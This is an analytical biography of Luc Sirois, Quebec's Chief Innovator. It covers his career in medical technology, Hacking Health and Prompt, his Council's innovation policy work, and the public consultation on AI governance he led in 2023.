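# Luc Sirois: career path to Quebec's Chief Innovator and role in AI governance

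## Education and career before public office

Luc Sirois is a Quebec engineer and health-technology entrepreneur. Since December 2020 he has been the province's first Chief Innovator (Innovateur en chef du Québec) and has headed the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec ("the Council"), which advises the government on innovation. The radio station 98.5 Montréal still called him Chief Innovator in its interview of 1 December 2026, *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser*.

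### Engineering, journalism and business school

Sirois studied electrical engineering at McGill University on a scholarship and graduated in 1992. According to *Leading the charge for innovation in Quebec* (Dougherty, 2023), a profile in McGill's alumni magazine, the telephone company Bell made him its director of marketing and new media in 1993. Digital services were changing the business quickly, and he wanted to understand the change better, so he went back to school to study communications and journalism at the Université de Montréal. A documentary he made there about the rock singer Martin Deschamps won the Prix Lisette-Gervais, a leading Quebec prize for students in the field.

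Sirois then did an MBA at Harvard because he wanted to know why some organisations work better than others. He graduated as a George F. Baker Scholar, an honour reserved for the top five per cent of a class. Dougherty doesn't give a year for the degree. It must have come after the Bell promotion and the Montreal studies, and before the few years of consulting that preceded a company founded in 2000, so Sirois probably earned it in the second half of the 1990s.

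Sirois worked as a consultant at McKinsey & Company in New York, Toronto, Zurich, Paris, London and Montreal. He reasoned that the firm would give him both international experience and a way to return home. By his count, only two or three of the roughly 25 Canadians who attend Harvard Business School each year go back to Canada. *La révolution de l'innovation pour l'avenir des nations* (Sirois and Unger, 2024), the write-up of a talk he gave to the École de Paris du management, attributes his decision partly to the De Gaspé Beaubiens, a Quebec business family. They came to the campus every year to urge students to return home and build something there.

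### Resonant Medical

Back in Montreal, he helped found Resonant Medical, which made equipment to guide radiotherapy for cancer. Clinicians plan radiotherapy using an earlier scan and usually deliver it over many sessions. Soft organs shift and change shape in the meantime, so a beam aimed at the planned spot can miss part of the tumour and hit healthy tissue.

Resonant's system, Restitu, used two 3D ultrasound images. Staff took one in the room with the planning scanner and the other when the patient came for treatment. The system measured how far the organ had moved and how its shape had changed, according to AuntMinnie's *Resonant gets 510(k)* (2004), a notice that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared Restitu for sale. Clinicians could use these measurements to adjust the beam.

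The idea came from a McGill researcher. Sirois and his associates made the researcher a partner, patented the technology, arranged its transfer to the new company and raised venture capital. In the talk, Sirois says he founded the company, but "co-founder" is more accurate. According to Health Imaging's *Elekta to buy Resonant Medical for nearly $30M*, the company dates from 2000, and its chief executive, Tony Falco, was also a founder.

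The hospital where the researcher had developed the technology did not welcome the company. Sirois says the team had to get onto the research site almost in secret to work on something that would help patients, and that the experience guided much of what he did later. This is his account alone. Other hospitals were more open. When Health Canada licensed Restitu, roughly 20 per cent of the country's radiation oncology centres were already using it in research, according to FDAnews' *Resonant Medical Receives Canadian Approval for Restitu*. Testing a device is a smaller commitment for a hospital than letting a start-up build one on the premises, but the figure suggests that the trouble lay partly with one institution, and not only with a medical world that Sirois described to Dougherty as "very strict and rigid and conformist".

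In December 2005 the company raised 24 million Canadian dollars, which it described in AuntMinnie's *Resonant raises more than $20 million* (2005) as the year's largest venture investment in a private Canadian medical-device firm. Elekta, a Swedish manufacturer of radiotherapy equipment, announced on 31 May 2010 that it was buying Resonant for 30 million, and the business became Elekta Canada. By then, clinics in five countries were using the machines every day, according to CNW's *Resonant Medical Co. of Montreal is purchased by Sweden-based global company Elekta*. The technology had worked, but the investors probably did less well, since the price was only 6 million more than the company had raised in the 2005 round alone.

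### TELUS Health

Sirois then joined TELUS, Canada's second-largest telecommunications company. TELUS had bought the health-software firm Emergis in 2008 (TELUS, *François Gratton*). Sirois became vice-president of consumer health at TELUS's new health division, according to Réseau Capital's biography *Luc Sirois*, which also lists undated posts at the companies Telesystem and Nightingale.

The digital-health projects at TELUS had large budgets and followed the traditional method, in which a team fixes the specification and plan at the start and delivers the whole product at the end. They dragged on and, after eighteen months, ended in what Sirois calls spectacular failures. He does not name the projects. The experience led him to prefer agile methods, in which a team builds a small working version, shows it to users, revises it and repeats the process. This exposes wrong guesses early, before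 they cost much.

In the talk, Sirois places his time at TELUS after the sale of Resonant. But the first Hacking Health event, in February 2012, came less than twenty-one months after that sale, and one eighteen-month failure would take up nearly all of that time. He may have stayed at TELUS for a while after Hacking Health began, or he may have left Resonant before Elekta bought it. His remark that TELUS had only just created its health division fits the second possibility a little better, but the talk and Réseau Capital's biography are not enough to settle the order.

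### Hacking Health

In 2012, Sirois co-founded Hacking Health, which included doctors and nurses in hackathons. A hackathon is a short event, often a weekend, at which programmers work intensely to build prototypes. Software companies had already run them for years.

Jeeshan Chowdhury, a medical student and another co-founder, set out the reasoning in *Hacking Health* (Chowdhury, 2012), a few months after the first event. He pointed out that programmers mostly write software they would use themselves, such as travel or banking apps, so they can judge whether it is good. In medicine the user is a nurse or surgeon, whom the programmer seldom meets and who has little time to learn programming. Health start-ups therefore kept making fitness and wellness apps, while hospitals continued to use pagers and fax machines. Large government and corporate projects had not helped either. Chowdhury described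 them as slow, over budget and in some cases scandalous, which is close to what Sirois says of his time at TELUS. On this view, programmers and clinicians needed contact with each other, which better technology alone would not provide.

The first event took place at McGill's Thompson House on 24 and 25 February 2012, according to the event website as brucem (2012), in *Hacking Health*, quoted it. The organisers began work with the participants earlier. They held a "pitch clinic" to teach health professionals how to explain a problem to technical people, and a meet-up to introduce developers and designers to the peculiarities of health care. Hacking Health's *The Hackathon*, the programme of an edition in Strasbourg, gives the timetable of a typical weekend:

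1. On Friday at 18:45, people who have an idea get one minute each on stage to present it.
2. From 19:30 the other participants join the projects that interest them. A team may start only if it has at least one developer, one designer and one health professional or patient.
3. The teams build their prototypes through Friday night, Saturday and Sunday morning. Coaches go round to help, among them engineers, designers, a data-protection lawyer, hospital staff and patient representatives.
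4. After a training session on Sunday morning, each team presents its prototype for three minutes and answers questions for two.
5. A jury deliberates for an hour and hands out prizes at 18:00.

Many of the prizes are practical help. Strasbourg's university hospitals, for instance, offered ten days of advice on regulation, security, intellectual property and deployment, the sort of access Resonant had lacked.

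The format worked at different sizes. Maclean's *Hacking health care* reported that the first event drew nearly 70 health professionals and some 160 designers and developers, who heard about 40 proposals and built 19 projects. One project, Text Rx, turned doctors' text messages about a patient into entries in the medical record and let them order tests and prescriptions by phone. Another used the depth sensor of a video-game camera to measure how much of a patient's body a burn covered; a Toronto plastic surgeon had proposed it because hospitals still did this with pencil and paper. Two years later, a Toronto event had 406 participants and 42 pitches, and a DJ drowned out anyone who spoke for more than a minute, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Combining health tech and creativity at Hacking Health Toronto* (2014). That same winter, a Montreal hospital joined as an organiser,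 as the same publication announced in *CHU Sainte-Justine, HEC Montreal to hold hackathon* (2014).

Some clinicians worried about giving away their ideas. The organisers left ownership to each team. Chowdhury argued that two days' worth of code has little value without the people who wrote it and a clinician who can test it.

Sirois said in 2024 that the events had spread to more than 50 cities, six of them in France. Dougherty counted chapters across Canada and in 21 other countries, and HEC Montréal's *Chief Innovation Officer, Government of Québec* places the movement in more than 20 countries. The numbers are compatible because Sirois's is for cities and the others are for countries. They show how far the format spread but are little evidence of whether the prototypes ever reached a patient.

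Chowdhury wrote in 2012 that there was little empirical data on whether hackathons lead to lasting companies. The best figure he could offer came from another organiser, Startup Weekend, which reported that 36 per cent of its groups were still working together after three months. Hacking Health tried to improve the odds with longer support. Sirois co-founded an accelerator and a small early-stage fund alongside it, and the McGill University Health Centre described a later version in Montreal that ran for three weeks and ended with eight teams pitching to investors. At least one project, Fizimed, which won in Strasbourg in 2016, was a working start-up when its partners returned for a later edition, but this does not show how many others lasted.

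### The Strasbourg doctorate

Sirois later wrote a doctoral thesis in management on how gatherings of this kind produce innovation. He defended it at the University of Strasbourg on 26 August 2024, more than three years after becoming Chief Innovator. Patrick Llerena of Strasbourg and Patrick Cohendet of the Montreal business school HEC Montréal supervised it, according to *Luc Sirois’s thesis defence* (2024), a notice from BETA, the university's economics laboratory. HEC Montréal's *Luc Sirois* lists him as an adjunct professor at the school.

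Sirois's *Catalyseurs d'espaces collaboratifs d'innovation performants* (2024) starts from the theory of the "middleground", which Cohendet had helped to develop. Sirois had explained the theory four months earlier in the Paris talk, using Hacking Health as the example. The middleground connects an "underground" of clinicians, engineers, designers and patients who have their own ideas with an "upperground" of institutions and companies looking for solutions. It needs a shared field of knowledge (in this case, health), projects, places and events. He added two ideas from research on industrial clusters. People who work near each other share a great deal face to face ("local buzz"), and people who move between clusters carry some of it further (through "global pipelines"). That would help explain how a Montreal format became established in Strasbourg.

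To keep work going after the founders tire, Sirois turns to "innovation commons", resources that a community builds up and shares. He distinguishes a social commons, the energy and contributions of the people in the network; a knowledge commons of shared information and know-how; and a symbolic commons, the "totem" places and events that people rally to. Sirois, a founder of Hacking Health, said in the talk that innovating repeatedly requires mobilising people beyond a party or a hackathon.

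*Reconsidering the dynamics of local knowledge creation* (Cohendet, Grandadam and Suire, 2021) had already linked the middleground to the commons, using fab labs (open workshops with digital tools) as its case. Going by his abstract, Sirois puts more weight on events than on buildings, and adds the claim that an informal group of enthusiasts can use commons to start such a space and then steer it. The abstract refers to "emblematic cases" without naming them. Hacking Health seems likely to be one, because the informal group resembles the movement's founders and scholars had already used the movement as a case in *Opening Innovation Across Layers of Practices* (2019). If so, Sirois was assessing his own work, and the word "performants" (high-performing) in his title would need independent evidence.

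### Prompt

Sirois's last job before public office was heading Prompt, a Quebec non-profit that arranges and part-funds research partnerships between companies and public researchers in information technology. A handful of university research leaders started Prompt in 2002 with seed money from a government agency, and put out a first call for projects on 29 November of that year, according to Prompt's *in good company*, a report on its first decade. Charles Despins was the founding president and still ran it ten years later. Madeleine Jean was general manager after a merger with another consortium in September 2014, according to the Council of Canadian Academies' *Madeleine Jean*. Dougherty gets this history wrong in writing that the Quebec government created Prompt and selected Sirois to lead it.

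The date Sirois took over is less clear. Innovations of the World's *Tackling A critical Innovation Challenge*, an undated text, includes a statement he signed as executive director and refers to Prompt's 15 years of building partnerships. That would put him in the job by about 2018.

Prompt's ten-year report includes a worked example of its funding under the 2011 tax rules. A company puts 100,000 dollars into a joint project with a university. Prompt adds 85,000 dollars and the federal research council NSERC adds 100,000, both paid directly to the university. The university keeps 27,750 dollars in fees, leaving 257,250 for research. Tax credits then return between 42,000 and 53,000 dollars to the company, reducing its net cost to between 47,000 and 58,000. Each dollar the company spends after tax credits therefore funds roughly 4.40 to 5.50 dollars of research.

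Prompt called this a return of five to one. The return is measured in research carried out, not sales, and the ratio is that high because taxpayers cover about four-fifths of the $285,000 that goes in. The scheme is a good deal for the company, but whether it is one for Quebec depends on how much of the research the company would have paid for anyway, which the example doesn't show.

In 2012 Prompt surveyed 130 companies and found that two-thirds did no research with universities, often because they expected paperwork or knew little about the benefits. Of those that did collaborate, 91 per cent wanted to continue. Besides providing money, Prompt found the right professor for a firm. It took no shares, patents or royalties in exchange, and required at least two companies and two research institutions in each project it funded. Prompt brought engineers and professors together much as Hacking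 Health did programmers and nurses, but its projects lasted years rather than a weekend and involved much larger sums. The government paid for a good part of this work. Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 218-2017* (2017) authorised up to 2.75 million dollars for the 2016–17 financial year.

Prompt's name stands for research partnerships in microelectronics, photonics and telecommunications, but its scope had widened by Sirois's time. Prompt (2019) said that it funded every branch of information technology, and listed AI and machine learning first. Sirois was therefore helping to fund AI research some years before the government asked him, in 2023, how to govern AI.

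His personal effect on Prompt is hard to establish. The statement he signed lists 414 publications, 67 patents and 297 new products, but those are totals for all nine of Quebec's industrial research groups, including Prompt. It also credits Prompt with more than 180 million dollars of economic value since it began, most of it from before he arrived. In his talk, he dwells on a chart from those years that compared countries by scientific publications and by patents per inhabitant. Some countries published a great deal and others mostly patented, and he concluded that governments approach research in quite different ways.

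According to Réseau Capital's biography, he also worked for the government at the same time, as strategic adviser to the minister of the economy and innovation. He advised on new ways to move inventions out of universities, innovation culture in institutions, companies started by scientists, and the spread of social innovations. He held both jobs when the government named him Chief Innovator in December 2020.

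## The office of Chief Innovator and the Council he heads

### The appointment

On 10 December 2020 Pierre Fitzgibbon, then Quebec's minister of the economy and innovation, announced that he was creating the Council and that Sirois would run it as director general, with the title of Chief Innovator. Fitzgibbon said that Quebec needed to bring entrepreneurs and researchers closer together and that Sirois could rally both groups, according to the ministry's press release, *Québec se dote d'un Conseil de l'innovation pour accompagner les entreprises* (CNW Telbec, 2020). Sirois had already been bringing the two groups together at Prompt and Hacking Health.

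The ministry gave the Council and the Chief Innovator a joint mandate in three parts:

- to raise the economic and social returns of innovation and entrepreneurship in sectors important to Quebec's future;
- to support companies and researchers by sharing know-how and good practice;
- to measure Quebec's performance in innovation through studies and comparisons with other places.

Sophie D'Amours, rector of Université Laval, became chair. The first members were Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion; Frantz Saintellemy of the technology company LeddarTech; Richard Chénier of Centech, a Montreal start-up incubator; Muriel Dubois of the farm co-operative Sollio; and Chantal Trépanier, a founder of Cognibox. The Council also took over QuébecInnove, an organisation that had spent three years encouraging companies to innovate.

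Element AI, a prominent Montreal AI company, had just been sold. *Quebec forms new Innovation Council amid restructuring of public research development* (Mann, 2020) reports that Quirion thought the company had struggled to turn its work into products, and that he hoped the Council could help others with that step. He also wanted government support to be easier for entrepreneurs to navigate. He added that Quebecers still tend to treat someone who tries and fails as an outsider, even though that person may have learned something useful for the next attempt.

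### What the office can and cannot do

The Council is a non-profit corporation under Part III of Quebec's Companies Act, according to a July 2023 decree (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023). Its mission is to advise the government and others, promote a culture of innovation, help companies perform better, and measure innovation. The Council describes itself as acting "primarily as an advisory committee" to the minister. It has no power to make rules, inspect companies or impose penalties. Sirois can recommend a law, but ministers and legislators decide whether to pass one.

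An interministerial committee is meant to keep Quebec's research and innovation policies consistent with one another. An assistant deputy minister chairs it, and the economy ministry calls on Sirois to help run discussions, present data and offer expertise, according to the Council's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026). The assistant deputy minister for science and innovation also has an observer's seat on the Council.

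Most of the known funding comes from the ministry. The 2023 decree authorised up to 12 million dollars over three years, with 6 million in 2023–24, then 4 million, then 2 million, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec. *Budget 2026-2027*, the Council's pre-budget brief to the provincial government, put its operating budget for 2025–26 at 4.8 million. The decree's last instalment would have covered less than half of that, so the Council must have had other grants or money left over from earlier years.

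Fitzgibbon announced Sirois's appointment himself and gave no term of office. The older post of chief scientist does have terms. Quirion, the first to hold it, began in 2011 and announced that he would leave at the end of his third term, according to CNW's *Un apport remarquable à l'écosystème de recherche scientifique pendant quatorze ans*. He was also chief executive of the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the public research fund. A 2024 statute governs the FRQ, whose mission is to support and promote research, according to its first annual report, FRQ (2026). The chief scientist therefore runs a body that funds research, while Sirois mostly has to persuade others to change how they spend their own money.

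### The innovation strategy

The Council's first large task was to help the ministry consult on SQRI2, the research and innovation strategy for 2022 to 2027. Representatives of more than 2,000 companies, institutions and other organisations took part, according to Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2022). Participants submitted more than 230 written briefs, and a ministry event in 2021 drew 2,500 people and 1,000 proposals.

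The government presented the strategy on 19 May 2022. It was worth nearly 7.6 billion dollars over five years, of which nearly 2 billion was new money. In *Stratégie québécoise de recherche et d'investissement en innovation 2022-2027*, the ministry later gave the total as about 7.5 billion.

Dougherty credits Sirois and his team with developing the strategy, but the Council says that the ministry wrote it and that the Council served as an outside adviser and helped run the consultations.

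SQRI2 also gave the Council several practical jobs, including the Baromètre de l'innovation, a collection of surveys and analyses of how much companies innovate. By the time of its impact report, the Council had published 14 industry analyses and 23 regional ones, exceeding its initial targets of 10 and 12.

The Council also had to rethink how Quebec subsidises companies' research and development (R&D). It released its conclusions in April 2024, after nearly twenty years of slowing business investment in R&D, according to CNW's *Dévoilement du rapport du Conseil de l'innovation du Québec*. Its 13 recommendations would have shifted tax incentives towards applied research, commercialisation and companies with high potential, at no extra cost to the government.

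The finance ministry supplied data and followed the work. The government then merged eight existing measures into one refundable tax credit, the CRIC, which also covers some of the spending needed to prepare a product for sale. Eric Girard, the finance minister, said the government had listened to the experts' recommendations, and the Council reports that the 2025–26 budget cited its work. This is the clearest case of Sirois's office changing policy. It is too early to know whether the credit will lead companies to do more research than they otherwise would.

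### The network of advisers

Quebec has more than 600 organisations that help companies innovate and about 250 funding programmes. Small companies can lose a lot of time working out which to approach. To help them, the Council trained people who already advised businesses, mostly in regional and municipal development agencies, instead of opening its own offices. Trainees take ten online lessons and practical workshops, then receive a certificate and access to AccèsPro, a directory of the available programmes and organisations.

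A company can get free help by filling in a form on the Council's website, InnoveICI. The system passes the request to an adviser according to the region and type of project. The adviser meets the company online and explains which sources of money or expertise fit.

The Council certified 73 advisers in the first year, 2022–23, and 765 in all by the time of its impact report. In its pre-budget brief, it said nearly 350 of them were active in economic development agencies. Companies sent the service 2,686 requests in the three years to March 2025. AI accounted for 12.6 per cent of requests, behind only software and other information technology.

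The Council's 2024–25 survey is good evidence that companies liked the service, but weak evidence that they innovated more because of it. Of the entrepreneurs who responded, 72 per cent said the service had encouraged or strengthened innovation in their company. But only about 60 of the 263 companies contacted (23 per cent) replied, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to answer. The effect respondents reported most often was seeking help for a future project.

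### Axelys

Sirois also helped to create Axelys, a non-profit that commercialises research from Quebec's public institutions. The government had announced the plan in July 2020, before his appointment. Three technology-transfer organisations, Aligo Innovation, SOVAR and Univalor, merged to form Axelys, which was to have a venture fund of 100 million dollars for companies at the earliest stage. Mann reported that Sirois would work closely with its leader.

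The work suited him because he had commercialised a university invention at Resonant Medical. The Council's impact report says he "contributed" to creating Axelys, but does not describe what he did there or give results.

### His diagnosis of Quebec

Sirois told Dougherty in 2023 that Quebec had talented people and abundant venture capital, but that its R&D was declining and it had too few engineers. His most concrete ambition, which he had mentioned to the newspaper La Presse in 2022, was to double the number of start-ups, but he gave Dougherty no starting figure or deadline. According to Innovations of the World, he told a meeting of business accelerators that fewer new companies were being created and that support programmes should create fewer administrative obstacles for entrepreneurs.

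He links weak innovation to low productivity, meaning that workers produce little wealth per hour. In *Luc Sirois at the Ghislain Dufour Business Forum*, Lupien recounts that Sirois advised companies to run many small projects and accept that some would fail, instead of betting on one large project. Sirois had drawn a similar lesson from the failed projects at TELUS.

By May 2026 he was putting more weight on what happens after a company innovates. In the Council's *Accélérer le Québec innovant* (2026), he argued that Quebec companies innovate but capture too little of the resulting value. A preliminary report from the Council's PIVOT 2026 event (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2026) attributes a significant part of the problem to culture and business practices, though it treats some causes as structural and beyond its scope. An office like his can most easily work on culture and business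 practices, since it can train and persuade managers but cannot set taxes or interest rates.

The Council's main evidence is a survey it runs every two years among companies with at least ten employees. The latest edition, *La Grande Enquête sur l'innovation* (2026), polled 1,552 decision-makers online between 4 November and 21 December 2025. The share of Quebec companies with at least one innovation project rose from 51 per cent in the 2022 edition to 69 per cent in 2024. It then fell to 55 per cent, according to the Council's *Grande Enquête 2026 Données complémentaires* (2026).

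| Province | Respondents, 2026 edition | Companies with a project, 2024 | Companies with a project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 750 | 69% | 55% |
| Ontario | 351 | 69% | 57% |
| British Columbia | 251 | 65% | 64% |
| Alberta | 200 | – | 59% |

In its brief to the government, the Council presented the fall as a reversal that left Quebec behind the other provinces. The drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, but Ontario's was almost as large, which suggests shared causes. Only British Columbia is clearly ahead of Quebec, since the gaps with Ontario and Alberta are within the margin of error for samples of this size.

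The survey also gives some support to Sirois's emphasis on culture. About a quarter of Quebec companies had no plans to innovate in the next three years, and almost half of those said they had no particular need to. The proportion without plans was nearly the same in Ontario, though, so this may not be specific to Quebec.

The Council argues that these companies are missing out, because innovative companies are 2.6 times as likely to expect sales growth above 5 per cent a year. The causation could run partly the other way, since a company that expects to grow has more money and more reason to start new projects.

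### Assessments and the fight for funding

In October 2025, the economy ministry evaluated the Council's work over the two years to March 2025. According to the Council, the ministry found its results satisfactory and its model effective, and concluded that it had exceeded every agreed target. Of the organisations surveyed, 83 per cent thought the Council's mission complemented the work of others in the field. The ministry was not really an outside evaluator, because it created the Council and pays for much of it.

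The Council's favourable marks are compatible with the fall in innovation across Quebec. Its annual budget of 4.8 million dollars is about 0.3 per cent of average annual spending under SQRI2, so it probably had little to do with the rise to 69 per cent or the fall that followed. It is fairer to judge the Council by its effect on policy, such as the tax credit.

The Council was nevertheless worried about its future. In the brief, it asked for 4.8 million dollars a year for three more years, without an increase for inflation. It also asked the government to reaffirm "unequivocally" the mandates of the Council and the Chief Innovator. It warned that a cut would immediately end work outside SQRI2, including its action plan on AI, and that a cut of more than a million dollars would also weaken the referral service.

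Sirois and D'Amours both kept their posts after Fitzgibbon left the ministry. Christine Fréchette was minister at the time of the strategy's mid-term meeting in October 2024, according to the ministry's *Stratégie québécoise de recherche et d'investissement en innovation 2022-2027* (2024), and Jean Boulet was minister when the Council published its impact report.

Sirois was again travelling Quebec's regions in late 2026. His first tour as Chief Innovator, begun in autumn 2022, had reached more than 2,000 people, about half of them entrepreneurs. In his interview with 98.5 Montréal on 1 December 2026, he described visits to companies in Chaudière-Appalaches, Bas-Saint-Laurent and Gaspésie, and recommended creativity, robots and automation to increase exports, productivity and jobs.

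## How AI governance was added to his work in 2023

The mandate the economy ministry gave Sirois in 2020 did not mention AI, and in January 2023 the Council still described its mission in general terms. That month he took over an organisation that promoted the use of AI, and in April the government asked him to lead a consultation on how Quebec should govern AI.

### Forum IA Québec joins the Council

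On 20 January 2023 the Council announced that it would absorb Forum IA Québec, which had coordinated the province's AI sector since April 2020. The merger took effect on 31 January. The Forum had advised on how to strengthen the sector and had Quebec included in an international ranking of AI powers, where it placed seventh. It had also built the Vitrine IA Québec, a website that helped companies wanting to use AI find tools, expertise and funding.

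The two organisations wanted companies and Quebec society to adopt AI faster, according to Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023). The Council's new network of innovation advisers could bring the Forum's tools to more companies. Sirois welcomed the chance to make AI "one of the pillars" of the Council's work. He hoped for a virtuous circle in which organisations found new uses for AI and bought what they needed from Quebec suppliers. In the announcement, he didn't mention risks, and only Marie-Paule Jeansonne, the Forum's chief executive, brought up ethics.

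Fitzgibbon said that AI was at the heart of SQRI2. The strategy provided 217.2 million dollars for AI, about 3 per cent of its total funding, including 125 million in additional money over five years.

### From an open letter to a mandate

In an open letter on 29 March 2023, several hundred researchers and technology figures asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, started the letter. According to Mila (2023), the signatories warned of serious risks to society and humanity and wanted developers to use the pause to work out safety protocols.

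Yoshua Bengio, founder and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, was one of the signatories. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said that AI was advancing unexpectedly fast and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

Eight days later, in Quebec's legislature, Liberal innovation critic Frédéric Beauchemin asked Fitzgibbon a question he had drafted with ChatGPT. Fitzgibbon answered that he would meet AI experts the following Wednesday to discuss ethics, and he invited the opposition parties, according to CTV News' *ChatGPT asks Quebec economy minister a question in parliament* (2023). The letter probably influenced the timing, although the minister's office did not cite it when later announcing the mandate.

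At the meeting, held at Mila on 12 April, Fitzgibbon, Bengio and others discussed the need to govern AI better. On the same visit, the minister announced 21 million dollars for Mila over three years, partly to speed up companies' adoption of AI. He said that responsible AI was essential "to ensure its acceptability and integration into business", according to Mila (2023).

Beauchemin thanked the minister for the invitation, but in the Parti libéral du Québec's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* (2023), he also called for a national public discussion on the future of AI and urged the governing party to be transparent.

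Fitzgibbon made the Council's mandate official on 27 April. According to the minister's office in *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the Council was to coordinate a "collective reflection" to help define the issues AI raises and ensure its "ethical and responsible" development and use. It was to consult experts and the public, then send recommendations to the government, which would decide what to do next. Diane Poitras, of Quebec's access-to-information commission, told the federal Parliament that the Council had to consider whether to regulate AI as well as how, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

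In January, the Council promised an "ambitious" vision for the AI sector. It repeated the sentence when it announced its plan on 4 May, but changed "ambitious" to "both ambitious and responsible" (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2023).

### How the consultation worked

The Council and the ministry set six themes. According to the Council's guide to the process, *Cahier de réflexion* (2023), the Council chose the people who would co-lead each theme with it, then worked with them to choose the experts.

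| Theme | Co-leads |
|---|---|
| Governance framework for AI | Sophie Larivière-Mantha (professional order of engineers), Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke) |
| Public investment in research and companies | Rémi Quirion (chief scientist), Julien Billot (Scale AI), Luc Vinet (IVADO) |
| Use of AI by the state | Kathy Malas (a regional health authority), Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation), Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec) |
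| Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO, a research centre), Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) |
| Democracy, environment, arts and culture | Lyse Langlois (OBVIA, an observatory on AI's social effects), Jocelyn Maclure (Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology), Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, an international AI centre) |
| Quebec's role in international governance | Valérie Pisano (Mila), Catherine Régis (Université de Montréal) |

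The Council planned to consult experts, then hear from civil society at public forums, and finally write a report. It later added an online call for contributions and held one large forum instead of several.

The leads first met the Council on 12 May. Most of the expert workshops began in June, and participants named the main issues and suggested what the government should do. The Council and the leads followed up with interviews and focus groups, while staff prepared five background papers on subjects such as existing law and the use of AI in public administration. Experts on four of the six themes met again in September or early October to check the findings and discuss disagreements. The Council and the leads then worked on the recommendations together and held their last session on 27 November.

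Nearly 250 people took part as experts or stakeholders, according to the Council's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024). They included AI researchers, company executives, lawyers, trade unionists, civil servants and representatives of the arts. The Council also held a workshop with more than twelve ministries, seven of which supplied lists of relevant reports or projects.

The timetable slipped slightly. In April, the minister's office said recommendations could arrive in the autumn. By October, the Council was aiming for the end of the year, according to its *Rapport d'activités préliminaire* (2023). Its final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024), is dated January 2024. The Council published it on 5 February, according to *Ready for AI* (2024), an article by the Canadian law firm BLG.

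### What the consultation could show about public opinion

The Council invited the experts for their knowledge of AI or its effects. Their discussions could show which problems specialists took seriously and which solutions they thought practical, but not how many Quebecers agreed.

The call for contributions was open to anyone with "expertise or a point of view" on AI's effects, according to the Council's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023). It ran from 8 June to 14 July. The Council advertised it in two newspapers, and Sirois promoted it in an open letter in La Presse. About 6,300 visits to the web page produced 601 responses. The Council discarded those that were incomplete, duplicate or submitted under false names, which left 422.

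According to the Council's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023), 89 per cent of respondents were university graduates, compared with 34 per cent of the general population. Twenty-nine per cent called themselves AI specialists, and another 53 per cent called themselves specialists in some other field. The Council warned that the results did not reflect public opinion. It had wanted informed arguments and new ideas more than a poll.

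With so many AI specialists among them, the respondents may well have been more optimistic than the public. Sixty-eight per cent expected AI to affect their lives positively within five years, and only 21 per cent expected the opposite. Only 7 per cent chose employment as a main risk, compared with 20 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion and 19 per cent for security. Yet many written comments expressed fear that AI would destroy whole sectors of employment, and people in the arts were especially worried. The Council had noticed a surge of responses when SODEC, Quebec's cultural funding agency, publicised the call, so the mix of opinions depended partly on who had passed on the invitation.

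The written answers were again more useful than the percentages. Legal liability was the most popular way to govern AI, at 34.8 per cent, while audits and certification each got about 14 per cent. But supporters of liability disagreed about who should be liable. Some feared government interference and wanted individual users to be responsible, while others feared the AI industry and wanted developers to be. The two groups would probably have opposed each other's laws.

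The forum on 2 November drew the largest audience. The Council's activity report gives the attendance as "more than 1,500 people" in one place and as nearly 1,500 registrations in another, with about 250 people attending in person in Montreal. The second account is more precise, and some registrants may not have watched. The master of ceremonies opened the day by reading a ChatGPT-generated fable in which a fox argues for leaving AI alone and an owl argues for caution.

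Experts presented preliminary recommendations, and the audience could respond in person, in an online chat or on a digital wall. The programme set aside two hours and twenty minutes for exchanges with the public in a day of more than eight hours. The Council's *Cahier de participation* (2023) says the forum was "not a public consultation" but a place to meet and exchange ideas. Participants could still raise objections that the experts had missed, and the Council had time to use them, since it met the leads again 25 days later.

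Beauchemin therefore got part of the national discussion he had asked for. The Council published a lot of material and let anyone comment, but it did not find out what a representative group of Quebecers wanted, which would have required a random-sample survey or a citizens' assembly.

### What Sirois said about AI

Sirois talked more about limits as the year went on. When he received the mandate in April, he said the consultation would give Quebec a vision "both responsible and ambitious", in which AI would serve economic, cultural, social and environmental development. In his November message to the forum, he wrote that AI would disrupt every sphere of human activity and brought great promise but also "enormous challenges".

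Sirois made his most direct comment on risk in the McGill profile of August 2023. Dougherty reports that Sirois shared some of Bengio's concerns but doesn't specify which. Bengio wanted "better guardrails" to keep AI secure and prevent humans from losing control of its development. Sirois spoke more mildly, saying he saw a lot of good in AI but wanted to be sure of having "responsible mechanisms". The remark shows that he supported safeguards of some kind, but it isn't evidence that he wanted a pause or worried much about losing control of AI. He may have been holding back, since the consultation was still under way and he would not discuss what the report might propose.

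Dougherty also describes Sirois as working "alongside" Bengio on the project. Bengio spoke by video at the forum about governing risks, but he was not one of the fifteen co-leads and is not on the Council's list of experts consulted. Pisano, Mila's chief executive, held its formal role.

### Was the Council the right body to ask?

The government asked the Council to consider AI's limits less than three months after the Council had taken on the task of speeding up AI adoption. It is unclear whether anyone publicly objected to this choice at the time, but critics were making a similar objection to the federal government's AI bill. In a collective letter of September 2023, the signatories argued that the federal industry department should not be the main or only author of a law with such deep effects on human rights, work and culture (BCCLA, 2023). On 7 December, a witness told a House of Commons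 committee that promoting and regulating AI were often incompatible roles, and that bodies with both inevitably favoured commercial interests (Chambre des communes, 2023).

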